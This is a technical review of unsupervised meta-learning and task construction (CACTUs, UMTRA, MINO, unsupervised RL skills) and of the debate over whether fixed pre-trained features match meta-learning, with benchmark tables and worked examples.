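The *no-free-lunch theorem* seems to rule out gains from training on tasks that assume nothing about the target. Roughly, all learning procedures perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Training that speeds up learning on some tasks must then slow it down on others, so a designer who knows nothing about the target has no reason to expect a gain.

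The red-circle task shows why this is a serious objection. Four objects (a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle) can be labelled A or B in 16 different ways. If the red square is A and the blue circle is B, four of these labellings remain. The red circle is A in two of them and B in the other two. A learner that had trained on all 16 equally would give each answer a probability of one half, so it would have learned nothing about the query from the support set. A larger support set would not help, because any unlabelled object would still be equally likely to be A or B.

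Gupta and colleagues reply that an agent can learn a lot about its environment without any reward, including how to reach particular states, how far apart they are, and what its actions do. This knowledge is useful for all the target tasks because they take place in that environment. Eysenbach and Gupta call the shared data or environment the "inductive bias with which we pay for our free lunch", alluding to the theorem's name. They make the same point about images, where constructed tasks all draw on one unlabelled dataset.

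The reply is convincing for control, and the success of random rewards supports it. A robot that has learned to walk has an advantage wherever its goal is. But the reply does not apply to searching for the goal. Uniform search takes ten episodes with ten goals because the learner does not know which goal is more likely. Its training has only taught it how to reach all ten.

This also means that these tasks do assume that the target has the same environment. If the robot's target tasks are on ice, what it learned about moving on a dry floor may mislead it. In the terms used for images, the approach protects against a wrong guess about what the learner must distinguish, but not against an input shift.

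The proof also requires deterministic dynamics. On a slippery floor, the same actions can lead to different places, so no skill reliably leads to a single state, and an agent that has found the goal once may not be able to return. Some states may also be impossible to reach, and then no policy can visit all states equally often. Gupta and colleagues leave random dynamics to future work.

Gupta and colleagues' extension from goals to other kinds of reward is valid but weak. They consider tasks in which the agent gets a reward only if it follows one secret sequence of states and actions exactly. The same algebra applies with sequences in place of goals, so the best search in the worst case tries all sequences equally often. For any ordinary reward function some sequence is best, so a guarantee for these harder tasks carries over. But even an agent with only two actions and 20 steps has more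 than a million sequences, and uniform search would need that many episodes on average. In most real tasks the agent gets feedback along the way, and Gupta and colleagues accept that the best way to explore may then be different.

"All tasks equally" also has no single meaning when the possible goals form a continuous space. Suppose a robot's goals lie anywhere in a circular room. A designer who draws the distance from the centre and the direction uniformly places half of the goals within half the radius, which is only a quarter of the floor. Another designer who draws points uniformly by area places only a quarter of the goals there. Both could say they favour no goal over any other. The choice of variables matters even more in Ant. DIAYN works with the whole state, so it treats a new way of falling over and a new place to walk to as equally good tasks, but the tests concern only position.

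The problem is even harder for classification, because training on every possible labelling is useless, as the 16 labellings of the four objects show. The designer therefore has to choose which groupings of the examples count as tasks. One way is to cluster the images. The designer can do this without knowing the target tasks, but has to assume that their classes look something like clusters.

### Tasks that change as the agent learns

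Gupta and colleagues generate all their tasks first and then train on them. Jabri, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Curricula for Visual Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, alternate between the two steps, and their agents see only camera images. Their program sorts the agent's recorded episodes into 16 clusters and turns each cluster into a task. A task's reward is high in states typical of its cluster, with an adjustable bonus for states that are rare in the agent's overall experience. The agent trains on these tasks and produces new episodes, and the program then sorts all the episodes again. The main experiments use five rounds.

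The learner is a recurrent network that keeps its memory between episodes of the same task, so the worst-case proof does not cover it. In a more demanding practical test, the agent had to work out from the reward which of five objects in a simulated room was the target and go to it. It had four episodes of up to 50 steps each, with its weights fixed. It succeeded in up to 71% of attempts when the room was the same in training and testing, and in up to 59% when the objects and their positions varied and the target objects were new. Agents that learned a single target from scratch needed more than a hundred times as much experience with the test reward to do as well.

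The failures came partly from misalignment. The test reward rose as the agent approached the object, so the agent sometimes identified the right object but stopped in front of it to keep collecting reward. Results were also weaker with a simulated robot arm that had to push an object to a given place. Jabri and colleagues attribute this partly to a large gap between the generated tasks and the test tasks, which depended on the object's position. They note that the most noticeable differences in an image don't necessarily matter for a task. They call this a no-free-lunch problem and expect it to get worse in more complex environments.

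Adapting the tasks during training helped the agents, which performed better after the later rounds than after the early ones. A version that relied only on a discriminator, as DIAYN does, transferred less well because its tasks became too similar. The agent had dropped some kinds of behaviour in favour of those easiest to tell apart, a weakness to expect from a method that rewards distinctness but not coverage. A version that generated all its tasks in advance found varied ones, but the agent had more trouble learning them from scratch.

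Generating tasks also took more computation. The full procedure ran for about a million episodes, while meta-training directly on the target tasks took about 400,000. Constructed tasks save the work of designing rewards, so the extra episodes can be worthwhile where simulation takes little compute, but they are much less worthwhile on a physical robot.

Even this method used a little knowledge of the target. Jabri and colleagues chose which version of each trained agent to test by checking performance on ten validation tasks, separate from the test tasks. They say some such check is necessary, because progress on the generated tasks need not mean progress on the target. A designer who has ten target tasks can also train on them, and Jabri and colleagues suggest combining the two sources. In their experiments, agents first trained on generated tasks needed far fewer episodes of meta-training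 on the target tasks than agents without that earlier training.

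## How tasks are built from unlabelled images

To build a task from unlabelled images, a program has to decide which images belong together. Every class in the task needs at least two such images, one for the support set and one for the query set. CACTUs, a 2018 method by Hsu and colleagues, gets them by grouping similar images from the collection. UMTRA, also from 2018, takes a single image and alters it to make the second.

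### Clusters as classes

CACTUs (short for "clustering to automatically construct tasks for unsupervised meta-learning") has four steps:

1. A network learns an *embedding* from the unlabelled images. This turns each image into a list of numbers, typically about 200, and similar images should get similar lists.
2. The program multiplies each position in the list by a random factor and runs *k-means*. This algorithm sorts the images into k clusters, and tries to make the squared distances between the images and their cluster's centre add up to as little as possible. The program repeats this 50 or 100 times with new factors. Each run gives one *partition* of the collection, usually into 500 clusters.
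3. For each task, the program picks a partition at random, then N of its clusters, then K + Q images from each cluster.
4. It assigns the task's labels to the clusters in random order. MAML or a prototypical network then trains on the task as if a person had labelled it.

The program picks large and small clusters equally often, so that a few big ones don't dominate the tasks. The learner trains on the original images, not the embeddings, because the target tasks have new classes that the embedding may represent badly. Training on images can lower accuracy slightly when the classes are not new. On 10-way 1-shot tasks with handwritten digits, where all ten digits also appeared in training, one version of CACTUs reached 92.7% from images and 94.8% from embeddings.

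For the coloured shapes, suppose the embedding has two numbers, one for shape (1 for a square, −1 for a circle) and one for colour (1 for red, −1 for blue). The program multiplies shape by a random factor a and colour by a random factor b, then splits the four objects into two clusters. If it groups them by colour, the squared distances to the cluster centres add up to 4a². If it groups them by shape, they add up to 4b². The best clustering has the smaller sum, so it follows colour if b is larger and shape if a is larger. Because the factors are random, some partitions produce colour tasks and others produce shape tasks.

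Four objects can be split into two groups in seven ways, but the optimal k-means solution is always the split by colour or the split by shape. Pairing the red square with the blue circle would give a within-cluster sum of squares of 4(a² + b²), and separating one object from the other three would give 8(a² + b²)/3. Both are higher than the better of the colour and shape splits. Training on every possible labelling teaches nothing, and clustering avoids this problem by leaving out groupings that don't match similarity in the embedding.

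### Why tasks need both variety and structure

Hsu and colleagues compared several ways of forming the groups on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. The table gives MAML's accuracy on 5-way 1-shot tasks with new characters, where random guessing would score 20%.

| Source of the training tasks | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random groups of images | 26.0% |
| Clusters of raw pixels | 30.6% |
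| No meta-training | 52.5% |
| Random cuts through the embedding | 62.4% |
| Embedding clusters, one partition | 66.5% |
| Embedding clusters, 100 partitions | 68.8% |
| True labels | 94.5% |

Tasks built from random groups of images are highly varied, but a network meta-trained on them is only half as accurate as one with no meta-training. Hsu and colleagues write that "practicing badly is worse than not practicing at all". As with the 16 labellings of the four coloured shapes, the support set doesn't help predict a query's label, so the learner does best by ignoring it. That strategy works badly on a real task, where the support set does help.

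Clustering images by their raw pixels fails for a related reason. Moving a character a few pixels to the side changes many pixel values but not the character, so the distance between two images' pixel values is a poor guide to whether they show the same thing. Even randomly partitioning a good embedding space works much better. Most of the useful structure therefore comes from the embedding, and k-means adds a few points of accuracy by keeping neighbouring images together.

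Structured training tasks can still fail to prepare a meta-learner for the target tasks. Hsu and colleagues also tried ACAI, the embedding method that had worked best on Omniglot, on photographs of objects and faces. ACAI learns by compressing images and reconstructing their pixels, and many of the pixels in photographs are background. The resulting clusters reflected only a few factors, such as background colour and pose. MAML quickly reached high accuracy on tasks built from these clusters, but what it learned did not help on the target tasks, a failure known as *meta-overfitting*.

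Varying how the images are grouped is more useful than adding tasks. A single partition into 500 clusters already gives about 255 billion sets of five clusters, compared with 7.6 million for the 64 training categories of miniImageNet. That may be why 99 further partitions added only 2.3 points on Omniglot. On miniImageNet, using 50 partitions instead of one raised 1-shot accuracy by about a point with one embedding and lowered it by 1.5 points with another. Extra partitions helped most on the handwritten digits, with an embedding that separated the digits poorly. There, 100 partitions raised 1-shot accuracy from 43.8% to 49.7% and 10-shot accuracy from 68.4% to 83.9%.

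### The gap to labelled tasks

On miniImageNet, the best version of CACTUs used an embedding called DeepCluster, which alternates between clustering images and training a network to predict the clusters. The table compares it with MAML trained on labelled tasks, for 5-way tests:

| Training tasks | 1 shot | 5 shots | 20 shots | 50 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 38.5% | 51.5% | 59.6% |
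| CACTUs | 39.9% | 54.0% | 63.8% | 69.6% |
| Labelled | 46.8% | 62.1% | 71.0% | 75.5% |

Labelled tasks beat constructed ones by 6.9 points at one shot, 5.9 points at 50, and up to 8.2 points in between. This only weakly supports Hsu and colleagues' supposition that the choice of training tasks matters less when the support set is large. At every number of shots, CACTUs achieves 63% to 66% of the improvement that labelled tasks bring over no meta-training.

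On Omniglot the gap narrows from 25.6 points at one shot to 11.1 at five, but at five shots the labelled learner is close to 100% accuracy and has little room to improve. It makes about a fifth as many errors as the CACTUs learner at one shot and about a tenth as many at five.

The size of the clusters may explain why the gap is so much wider on Omniglot. The training split has 1,100 characters with 20 drawings each, so 500 clusters hold an average of 44 drawings, equivalent to more than two characters. A learner that trains on such clusters gets little practice at telling similar characters apart, which the test requires. On miniImageNet, there are more clusters than categories, with 500 clusters for 64 categories, or about eight per category. CACTUs used the same number of clusters for both datasets to avoid tuning it to each test.

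Using more unlabelled images did not close the gap between CACTUs and labelled tasks. Hsu and colleagues repeated the miniImageNet test after meta-training on 964 ImageNet categories. With five examples per class, CACTUs reached 76.4% and labelled tasks reached 86.2%. A linear classifier on the embedding that had produced the clusters reached 79.1%, so the constructed tasks added nothing to the embedding at that number of examples. With one example per class, CACTUs was still slightly ahead of the linear classifier. In the smaller miniImageNet experiment, it had been ahead at every number of examples tested, by 10 points with one per class and 4 points with 50.

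All these labelled tasks were close to ideal for the test. The face tasks of Hsu and colleagues were less well matched, so they are more relevant to the 2018 conjecture. In each task, one class combines three attributes, such as young people with straight hair and no sideburns, and the other has the opposite of all three. The labelled training tasks used the first 20 attributes in alphabetical order and the test tasks used the last ten, so no training task used a test attribute. Training on labelled tasks still gave much better results, 87.1% against 75.0% for the best constructed tasks. The mismatch may have been mild, because attributes of faces are often related, and practice with beards probably helps with sideburns. But the result shows that constructed tasks don't always win when the training and test attributes differ.

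Later methods have come closer to matching labelled tasks. Dong, Shen and Shao (2022), in *Rethinking Clustering-Based Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Meta-Learning*, trace the weakness of CACTUs to embeddings that do not form clean clusters, which makes its classes inconsistent or too uniform. They report that, with an embedding better suited to clustering, constructed tasks did better than labelled ones in two of their benchmark settings. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Meta-Learning Out?*, let the number of clusters vary from task to task. Their method, MINO, reached 44.7% on miniImageNet at one shot, 2.1 points below labelled tasks.

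This comparison favours the constructed tasks, however, because MINO also changes how the learner trains, while the labelled figure of 46.8% is unchanged from 2018. Better learners improve results with labelled tasks too. *Assume, Augment and Learn* (Antoniou and Storkey, 2019) reports 52.2% for labelled tasks with an improved version of MAML, though on a slightly different split of the dataset.

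### Altered copies as queries

UMTRA, introduced in *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Image Classification* (Khodadadeh, Bölöni and Shah, 2018), builds tasks without clustering. It draws N images at random from the unlabelled collection and labels them 1 to N to form the support set. It then alters each image, for example by shifting it or changing its colours, and the altered copies form the query set with the same labels. MAML adapts to the originals and is evaluated on the copies. Each image is therefore treated as its own class, as it also is in *Revisiting Unsupervised Meta-Learning* (2020).

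Meta-training on these tasks helps little without the alteration, or *augmentation*. When the queries are exact copies, the learner can succeed by recognising images it has just seen, and accuracy on Omniglot was 52.9%, barely above the 52.5% for no meta-training. Blanking out random pixels raised it to 56.2%, and better training settings raised that to 67.0%. Adding random shifts of up to six pixels brought accuracy to 83.8%. Larger shifts of nine to twelve pixels, in images 28 pixels wide, reduced it to 77.0%. The copy has to differ from the original about as much as two real members of a class differ from each other.

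Having more images explains only part of the benefit. When Khodadadeh and colleagues skipped meta-training and instead added altered copies of images to the target tasks' support sets, accuracy rose by only about three points on Omniglot and one on miniImageNet.

UMTRA beats CACTUs by 15 points on 1-shot Omniglot tasks. This may be because the CACTUs clusters are too coarse there, whereas UMTRA makes the learner distinguish single drawings. On miniImageNet, both methods score 39.9% at one shot, and CACTUs leads by 2.5 to 3.2 points with more examples. Labelled tasks still give better results than either method but need far more annotation. For a 5-way 1-shot task on Omniglot, labelled MAML uses 24,005 labels, compared with five for UMTRA.

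Video offers a less artificial way to make a second example. Khodadadeh and colleagues took the support example and the query from different segments of the same video. They meta-trained their method, UMTRA, on one collection of human actions and tested it on 5-way 1-shot tasks from another. It reached 60.3% accuracy, compared with 45.5% for ordinary pre-training on the first collection and 71.1% for meta-training on labelled tasks. A program can also build tasks from text by hiding the same word in several sentences and treating that word as their class.

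Antoniou and Storkey independently developed nearly the same method, and their version helps explain why random groups fail in the CACTUs experiments. To train a 5-shot learner, they put five random images in each class, so a "class" may contain five unrelated characters. The queries are altered copies of those same images. On 5-way 5-shot Omniglot tasks, the learner reached 98.0%, compared with 86.9% without meta-training and 99.9% with labelled tasks. Hsu and colleagues' random groups gave 25.7% on the same kind of test. The learners differed slightly, but the main difference is in the queries. The images in a class can be arbitrary as long as something in the support set makes each query predictable.

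### When two sampled images share a class

UMTRA assumes that randomly drawn images belong to different classes. How often this is wrong depends on the number of classes in the collection. If there are c large classes of equal size, five images all come from different classes with probability

(1 − 1/c)(1 − 2/c)(1 − 3/c)(1 − 4/c).

For five randomly drawn images to all come from different classes, the second must differ in class from the first, the third from the first two, and so on. Multiplying the probabilities of these steps gives 0.85 for the 64 training classes of miniImageNet, so about 15% of tasks contain at least two images from the same class.

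| Classes in the collection | Tasks in which at least two of five images share a class |
|---|---|
| 964 | 1% |
| 64 | 15% |
| 20 | 42% |
| 10 | 70% |

Larger tasks have more collisions. With 20 images drawn from 64 equally common classes, 96% of tasks contain at least one collision. Collisions are also more likely when the classes are unequal. If one of the 64 classes supplies half of the images and the others share the rest equally, the share of five-image tasks with a collision rises from 15% to 83%. This problem doesn't show up in benchmarks because their designers balanced the classes, but a hospital's archive might consist mostly of scans from healthy patients.

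These percentages make the problem look worse than it is. A task with five images contains ten pairs, and with 64 equal classes each pair has only a 1 in 64 chance of sharing a class. The task is also still solvable when two images do share a class. If two of the five show dogs, each altered copy still resembles its own original more than the other dog. The learner gets some practice at telling individual dogs apart, which is unhelpful if the target class is "dog" but could be useful if the target classes are breeds.

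Wrong labels are a harsher test because they make some queries unpredictable, but MAML tolerates them fairly well. When Guan and colleagues corrupted 15% of the training labels on miniImageNet, MAML's 1-shot accuracy fell from 46.8% to 41.6%, while an ordinary classifier's fell from 47.0% to 38.9%. This tolerance matters for CACTUs because some of its clusters mix several kinds of object or have no recognisable theme.

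### Generated images and borrowed classifiers

A program can also generate the images for a task. LASIUM, the method of Khodadadeh, Zehtabian and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Meta-Learning through Latent-Space Interpolation in Generative Models*, uses a network that turns points in an abstract space into realistic images. The program picks N points that are far apart, one for each class. To get another member of the class at point z, it can move part of the way towards a distant point v:

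z′ = z + α(v − z)

A small α gives near-copies, and a larger α gives a broader class. LASIUM scored within about 1.5 points of UMTRA on 1-shot tasks from both Omniglot and miniImageNet. Vettoruzzo and colleagues note that such methods depend on the quality of the generated images.

A recent alternative borrows its groupings from classifiers that other people have trained and published. Sun, Tanaka and Iwata (2026), in *Labeled-Data-Free Meta-Learning*, run each classifier on the unlabelled images and use its predicted probabilities as labels. Human annotation therefore enters indirectly, through the data that trained the classifiers. Since some classifiers suit the images better than others, the tasks from each one get the weight

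w = exp(−α · average entropy of the predictions + β · entropy of the average prediction).

The weight is high if the classifier is confident about each image and spreads the images evenly over its classes. With α = β, the exponent is α times the mutual information between image and label, the same measure that Gupta and colleagues maximise for a robot's skills and final states. It has a similar limitation here, because a classifier that confidently sorted photographs by background colour would get a high weight even if the target tasks had nothing to do with backgrounds.

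### What the designer assumes

Each of these methods favours some distinctions between images over others. In UMTRA the choice is explicit, because the learner practises ignoring whatever the augmentation changes. Suppose the augmentation recolours images at random. A red square and its blue copy then have the same label, so the learner comes to rely on shape and will label the red circle B. If the augmentation distorts shapes and leaves colours alone, the learner will label the circle A. The designer of a fruit classifier should therefore avoid augmentations that change colours. Flipping images is harmless for most animals but not for letters, because it turns a "b" into a "d".

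The best augmentation also differs between datasets. Antoniou and Storkey found that warping the drawings in Omniglot raised 1-shot accuracy from 75.8% to 88.4%, perhaps because warping resembles natural variation in handwriting. Warping made almost no difference to 1-shot accuracy on miniImageNet. Blanking out pixels raised accuracy by about ten points on Omniglot and lowered it by about two on miniImageNet, but they blanked out a larger share of the pixels on miniImageNet.

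Knowledge from labels can also enter through the augmentation. UMTRA reached 39.9% accuracy on miniImageNet with AutoAugment, but 35.1% with alterations chosen by hand. An earlier project had found AutoAugment's alterations by searching for ones that help a classifier on labelled ImageNet images, so Antoniou and Storkey object that using them partly defeats the purpose of learning without labels.

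In CACTUs, the assumptions about which features matter come from the embedding. Random factors can make colour count for more or less, but if the embedding has discarded colour, no partition will produce a colour task. The designer may not know what the embedding has kept, and usually has to inspect the clusters or test on labelled tasks to find out.

CACTUs also uses some knowledge of the target tasks, namely the kind of image and the task format, but not which distinctions they will test. Hsu and colleagues took the unlabelled images from the same dataset as the target images. They set the number of classes per training task to the maximum used in the tests, which was 20 on Omniglot, five on miniImageNet and two on faces. UMTRA likewise assumes that the unlabelled images come from the target distribution, and that the collection contains many more classes than a target task.

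Results on faces show how much the unstated assumptions can matter, because the same photographs can be used for different target tasks. When the target is a combination of attributes, CACTUs is 12 points behind labelled tasks, as described above. In the LASIUM experiments, the target was to recognise people, and the labelled training tasks used photographs of other people. On 5-way 1-shot tasks, CACTUs reached 41.4% and UMTRA 39.3%, while labelled tasks reached 85.5%. With five examples per class, CACTUs reached 62.7% and UMTRA 60.4%, both below the 66.5% reached without meta-training.

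A likely reason is that neither method gives the learner practice at recognising one person across different photographs. Faces in a cluster tend to share a pose or a hairstyle, and an altered copy of a photograph keeps the expression and usually the lighting. The learner needs tasks that put quite different pictures of the same person in one class, and here only the labelled tasks did that.

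## The case that features matter more than the choice of tasks

If features matter more than the choice of tasks, training on small tasks should add little to a good backbone with a simple classifier on top, whether people labelled the tasks or a program constructed them. In the larger CACTUs experiment, for example, a linear classifier on the embedding beat the meta-learner with five examples per class.

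### One large classification problem

The best-known evidence is an experiment by Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*. They pooled all the training classes of a benchmark (64 on miniImageNet) into one problem and trained an ordinary classifier on it, without any practice on small tasks. They removed the output layer and froze the rest of the network, which turns each image into a fixed list of features. For each test task, they fitted logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to the features of the support set.

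The table compares their method with MetaOptNet, one of the best meta-learners of the time, on 5-way tasks. Both used the same 12-layer backbone. In the last row, a second network also learned to reproduce the first one's predicted probabilities, which contain information about which classes look alike.

| Method | miniImageNet, 1 shot | miniImageNet, 5 shots | tieredImageNet, 1 shot | tieredImageNet, 5 shots |
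|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaOptNet | 62.6% | 78.6% | 66.0% | 81.6% |
| Fixed features | 62.0% | 79.6% | 69.7% | 84.4% |
| Fixed features, second network | 64.8% | 82.1% | 71.5% | 86.0% |

The size of the backbone made more difference than the choice between MetaOptNet and the basic version of fixed features. Fixed features reached 55.3% on one-shot miniImageNet with a four-layer backbone, 6.8 points less than with 12 layers. The two methods never differed by more than 3.8 points.

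Good features did not require labels either. With a larger backbone, features learned without labels reached 56.1% accuracy at one shot and 73.9% at five shots, compared with 57.6% and 73.8% for features learned from labels. A designer whose labelled tasks are misaligned can therefore use features learned without labels instead of training on either those tasks or constructed ones.

The choice of simple classifier also matters. On the 12-layer features, labelling each query by its nearest support example gave 56.3% at one shot and 70.0% at five. Logistic regression raised these figures to 58.7% and 78.3%, a much larger gain at five shots than at one.

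The red-circle task suggests why. Suppose a backbone describes each object with two numbers, ±a for shape and ±b for colour. The squared distance from the red circle is 4a² to the red square and 4b² to the blue circle. The nearest example is therefore the red square (label A) if a is smaller than b, and the blue circle (label B) if a is larger. The relative scale of the features acts as a prior that is the same for every task. If the support set also has a blue square labelled B, a linear classifier can learn to rely on colour alone, whatever the scale. So fixed features can be enough with several examples but give the wrong answer with only one.

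### Pooling is also a choice of task

The 64-class problem is itself a large labelled task, and its labels still determine which distinctions the backbone learns. The experiment is therefore evidence that a network does not need training on small tasks, but not that the content of its training is unimportant.

Pooling also depends on a special property of these benchmarks, as Tian and colleagues point out. Each image belongs to exactly one class, and that class means the same thing in every task. When they trained the backbone with separate output layers instead of one for all classes, one-shot accuracy on miniImageNet fell from 62.0% to 58.5%.

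Tasks about coloured shapes lack this property. A red square shares a class with a red circle in a colour task and with a blue square in a shape task. A designer could still pool the tasks by giving every combination, such as "red square", its own class, but ten attributes with two values each give 1,024 combinations.

### Task diversity and the tie with MAML

In *The Curse of Low Task Diversity*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2022) suspected that earlier comparisons had favoured fixed features because the methods used different backbones and training procedures. They trained MAML and an ordinary classifier with the same backbone and optimiser until neither improved further. On 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet tasks, a small network reached 62.4% accuracy with MAML and 60.1% with fixed features, and the margins of error overlapped. Across two datasets with two backbones each, three of the four comparisons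 showed no clear difference, and MAML did better in the fourth.

Their explanation is that the tasks in these benchmarks are too similar. To measure this, they define a *diversity coefficient*, which they compute as follows:

1. Draw a 5-way task with 20 images per class.
2. Take a fixed network, the *probe*, and refit only its output layer to the task.
3. For each weight wⱼ in the rest of the probe, compute Fⱼ, the average of (∂ log p(y|x)/∂wⱼ)². This measures how strongly the predictions depend on that weight. The list F of these values is the task's fingerprint.
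4. Measure the distance between two tasks with fingerprints F and G as 1 − F·G/(|F||G|), and average it over many pairs.

The distance is 0 if two tasks depend on the same weights in the same proportions, and 1 if they depend on entirely different weights. With 500 tasks (124,750 pairs), miniImageNet scored between 0.06 and 0.12, depending on the probe. Miranda and colleagues call this low because the maximum is 1, but that is not a useful comparison, since even the most diverse collection in their follow-up study scored 0.19.

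The coefficient also measures how diverse the training tasks are, but not how well they match the target tasks, so a set of shape tasks has the same coefficient whether the target tasks are about shape or colour.

Still, the explanation is right about a limit of benchmarks whose tasks all come from one labelled dataset. Such tasks usually depend on a single kind of distinction, so the same features work for training and test tasks, and practice on small tasks adds little. A tie on such a benchmark is weak evidence that the choice of tasks doesn't matter, because the benchmark barely varies that choice.

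It is less clear whether low diversity causes the tie. Both original datasets had low diversity, so they can't show whether higher diversity would break it. In additional tests with artificial data, the classifier began to outperform MAML as diversity rose.

*Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?*, the 2023 follow-up by Miranda, Yu and colleagues, covers 21 benchmarks and finds the opposite trend. They counted a win when one method beat the other by more than one percentage point. On high-diversity benchmarks, MAML won 18 comparisons, the classifier won 6, and 18 were ties. On low-diversity benchmarks, the classifier won 20, MAML won 19, and one was a tie.

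So the methods are equal at low diversity only on average. MAML was ahead by up to one standard deviation on aircraft and on birds, while the classifier was ahead by up to 1.3 standard deviations on textures and 1.2 on flowers. The trend also reverses within the low-diversity group, where MAML did better on the three least diverse datasets and the classifier did better on five of the six most diverse. Something other than the diversity coefficient must account for most of these differences.

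### Broad features are not always enough

Whether MAML or an ordinary classifier does better may depend on how closely the test tasks resemble the training tasks. Huisman, Plaat and van Rijn (2023), in *Understanding Transfer Learning and Gradient-Based Meta-Learning Techniques*, compared the two on three backbones. They measured how broad the features were by freezing each network and training a new output layer to separate all the test classes at once. Ordinary training gave the broadest features in every setting. They attribute the mixed record of the two methods to MAML specialising in tasks like those it trained on, while broad features remain useful when the target is different.

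But breadth did not reliably predict few-shot accuracy. Narrower features went with higher accuracy among MAML networks trained and tested on miniImageNet (a correlation of −0.77), while broader features did among those trained on birds and tested on miniImageNet (0.90). Each correlation comes from 15 networks with only three different backbones, so it may partly reflect backbone depth.

Huisman and colleagues also replaced MAML's learned output layer with a random one before each new task. Accuracy fell, and extra gradient steps did not close the gap. MAML had therefore learned a good starting point for the output layer in addition to its features.

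### How much label information each method uses

Guan and colleagues object that the usual comparison is unfair to meta-learning for another reason. To assign an image to one of miniImageNet's 64 training classes, an annotator has to supply 6 bits of information (log₂ 64). Assigning it to one of the five classes in a single task takes only 2.3 bits. They therefore give both methods the same total amount of label information, H, for m images. With C equally common classes, the expected number of correct labels is then

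m′ = (m/C)·e^(H/m),

where H is in natural units (ln instead of log₂). If H = m ln C, every label is correct. If H = 0, the labels are random guesses, and one in C is correct. If H = m ln 5, all the labels in 5-way tasks are correct, but an ordinary classifier with 64 classes has correct labels for only 5 images in 64, or 8%.

From this they derive upper limits on the *generalisation error*, the gap between a learner's error in training and its error on new data. These limits shrink with the square root of the number of training examples. For an ordinary classifier, the examples are the m′ correctly labelled images. For a meta-learner, they are whole tasks. If each task has C₂ classes with k images each, and no image appears in two tasks, there are m′/(kC₂) of them. After substituting for m′, with C₁ classes in the whole dataset, the main terms are proportional to

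- √(C₁/(m·e^(H/m))) for the ordinary classifier
- √(kC₂²/(m·e^(H/m))) for the meta-learner.

The meta-learner has the tighter limit if kC₂² < C₁. For 5-way tasks with one support image and one query image per class, kC₂² is 50, far below the roughly 1,600 characters in Omniglot.

The proof assumes that wrong labels are useless and that removing one image or task from training barely changes the loss. Even if these assumptions hold, a tighter upper limit doesn't guarantee a lower error. The two limits also concern different problems, since the classifier's covers new images of its training classes and the meta-learner's covers new tasks.

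The condition is harder to meet on smaller datasets. With miniImageNet's 64 training classes, a kC₂² of 50 is only just low enough, and using 15 query images per class instead of one raises it to 400. In support, Guan and colleagues cite a test on 3D objects in which MAML beat the ordinary classifier by 52.5% to 48.1% with equal label information. But that dataset has only 40 classes, so the condition fails and the classifier has the tighter limit. They argue that their limit for meta-learning is too pessimistic because real tasks can share images. If they are right, a designer cannot use the condition to choose between the methods.

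Their model of a small budget also disadvantages the classifier. With H = m ln 5, an annotator could label 39% of the miniImageNet images perfectly and skip the rest. That would give the classifier five times as many correct labels as the formula does.

Wang, Falk and colleagues (2022) use a similar argument to reach the opposite conclusion in *Robust Meta-Representation Learning via Global Label Inference and Classification*. They give both methods the same correct labels, but count N images for the classifier and only T tasks for the meta-learner. This makes the classifier's limit tighter by a factor of about √(N/T), or 10 if each task has 100 images. Their argument requires *global labels*, meaning that a class has the same name in every task, and assumes that features which separate the training classes also suit new ones.

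The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether global labels are available without extra work. In standard benchmarks they are, because the program that draws the tasks already has them. If different people annotated each task for their own purposes, global labels would take extra work to get, and the objection by Guan and colleagues is much stronger.

A designer who lacks global labels may still be able to recover them. Wang and colleagues first meta-learn features, then group classes from different tasks whose average features are close, never merging two classes from the same task. They then train an ordinary classifier on these groups, and report that this is competitive with using the true global labels.

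### Wrong labels and MINO

The case for meta-learning is stronger when some labels are wrong. MAML's tolerance of wrong labels on miniImageNet, mentioned earlier, is part of a larger comparison in which Guan and colleagues used the same four-layer backbone for both methods and tested them on 5-way 1-shot tasks:

| Wrong labels | Omniglot, classifier | Omniglot, MAML | miniImageNet, classifier | miniImageNet, MAML |
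|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 94.5% | 47.0% | 46.8% |
| 15% | 82.4% | 91.6% | 38.9% | 41.6% |
| 30% | 64.7% | 80.7% | 29.7% | 37.5% |

Wrong labels affected how much every layer of the classifier changed during training, but in MAML they mostly affected the output layer, which adapts to each task anyway.

The tie in the first row may depend on a weak classifier. Tian and colleagues reached 55.3% on miniImageNet with a four-layer backbone of the same width, which is eight points higher than the classifier in that row. The classifier in the 2022 comparison by Miranda and colleagues also looks weak. It reached 60.1% at five shots, while the four-layer network of Tian and colleagues reached 71.6%. A comparison that uses the same backbone for both methods is still unfair if one method has better training settings.

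Some labels will inevitably be wrong when a program creates them, and Guan and colleagues designed MINO to cope with this. It clusters features from a pre-trained backbone with DBSCAN, which finds dense regions. A point with enough neighbours within a set radius starts a cluster, which spreads to neighbouring dense points and leaves out isolated ones. The designer chooses the radius and the minimum number of neighbours but not the number of clusters, so the number of classes varies between tasks. MINO also gives less weight to tasks that abruptly change the network's features, since this is a sign of wrong labels.

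On miniImageNet, MINO is slightly behind training on labelled tasks at one shot, and the gap does not widen much with more examples. It is between 1.1 and 2.2 points from 5 to 50 shots. At five shots, for example, MINO scores 60.4% and training on labelled tasks scores 62.1%. On Omniglot at one shot, the scores are 93.8% for MINO and 94.5% for labelled tasks. MINO also beat the next best method without labels by almost three points on average over ten settings.

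When labels come from clustering, practice on small tasks can matter a great deal, even though the clusters themselves depend on good features. In tests that replaced parts of MINO, using ordinary classifier training instead of meta-learning lowered accuracy on 5-way 1-shot Omniglot tasks from 93.8% to 74.3%. Using k-means with a fixed number of classes instead of DBSCAN lowered it to 87.1%. The 93.8% baseline is MINO's main result, because the "full method" row in these tests repeats another method's scores.

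### Changing only the tasks

Most of these experiments compare training methods, not tasks with different content. To test whether features matter more than the choice of tasks, an experiment would have to change only the tasks and keep the backbone and the amount of label information fixed.

The experiment could use coloured shapes and start from one frozen backbone, trained without labels, that represents both shape and colour. One learner would train on shape tasks and another on colour tasks, with equal numbers of labels. A third would train on tasks built without labels, and use its labels only to choose between saved versions of the network. All three would then be tested on colour tasks with one, five and twenty examples per class.

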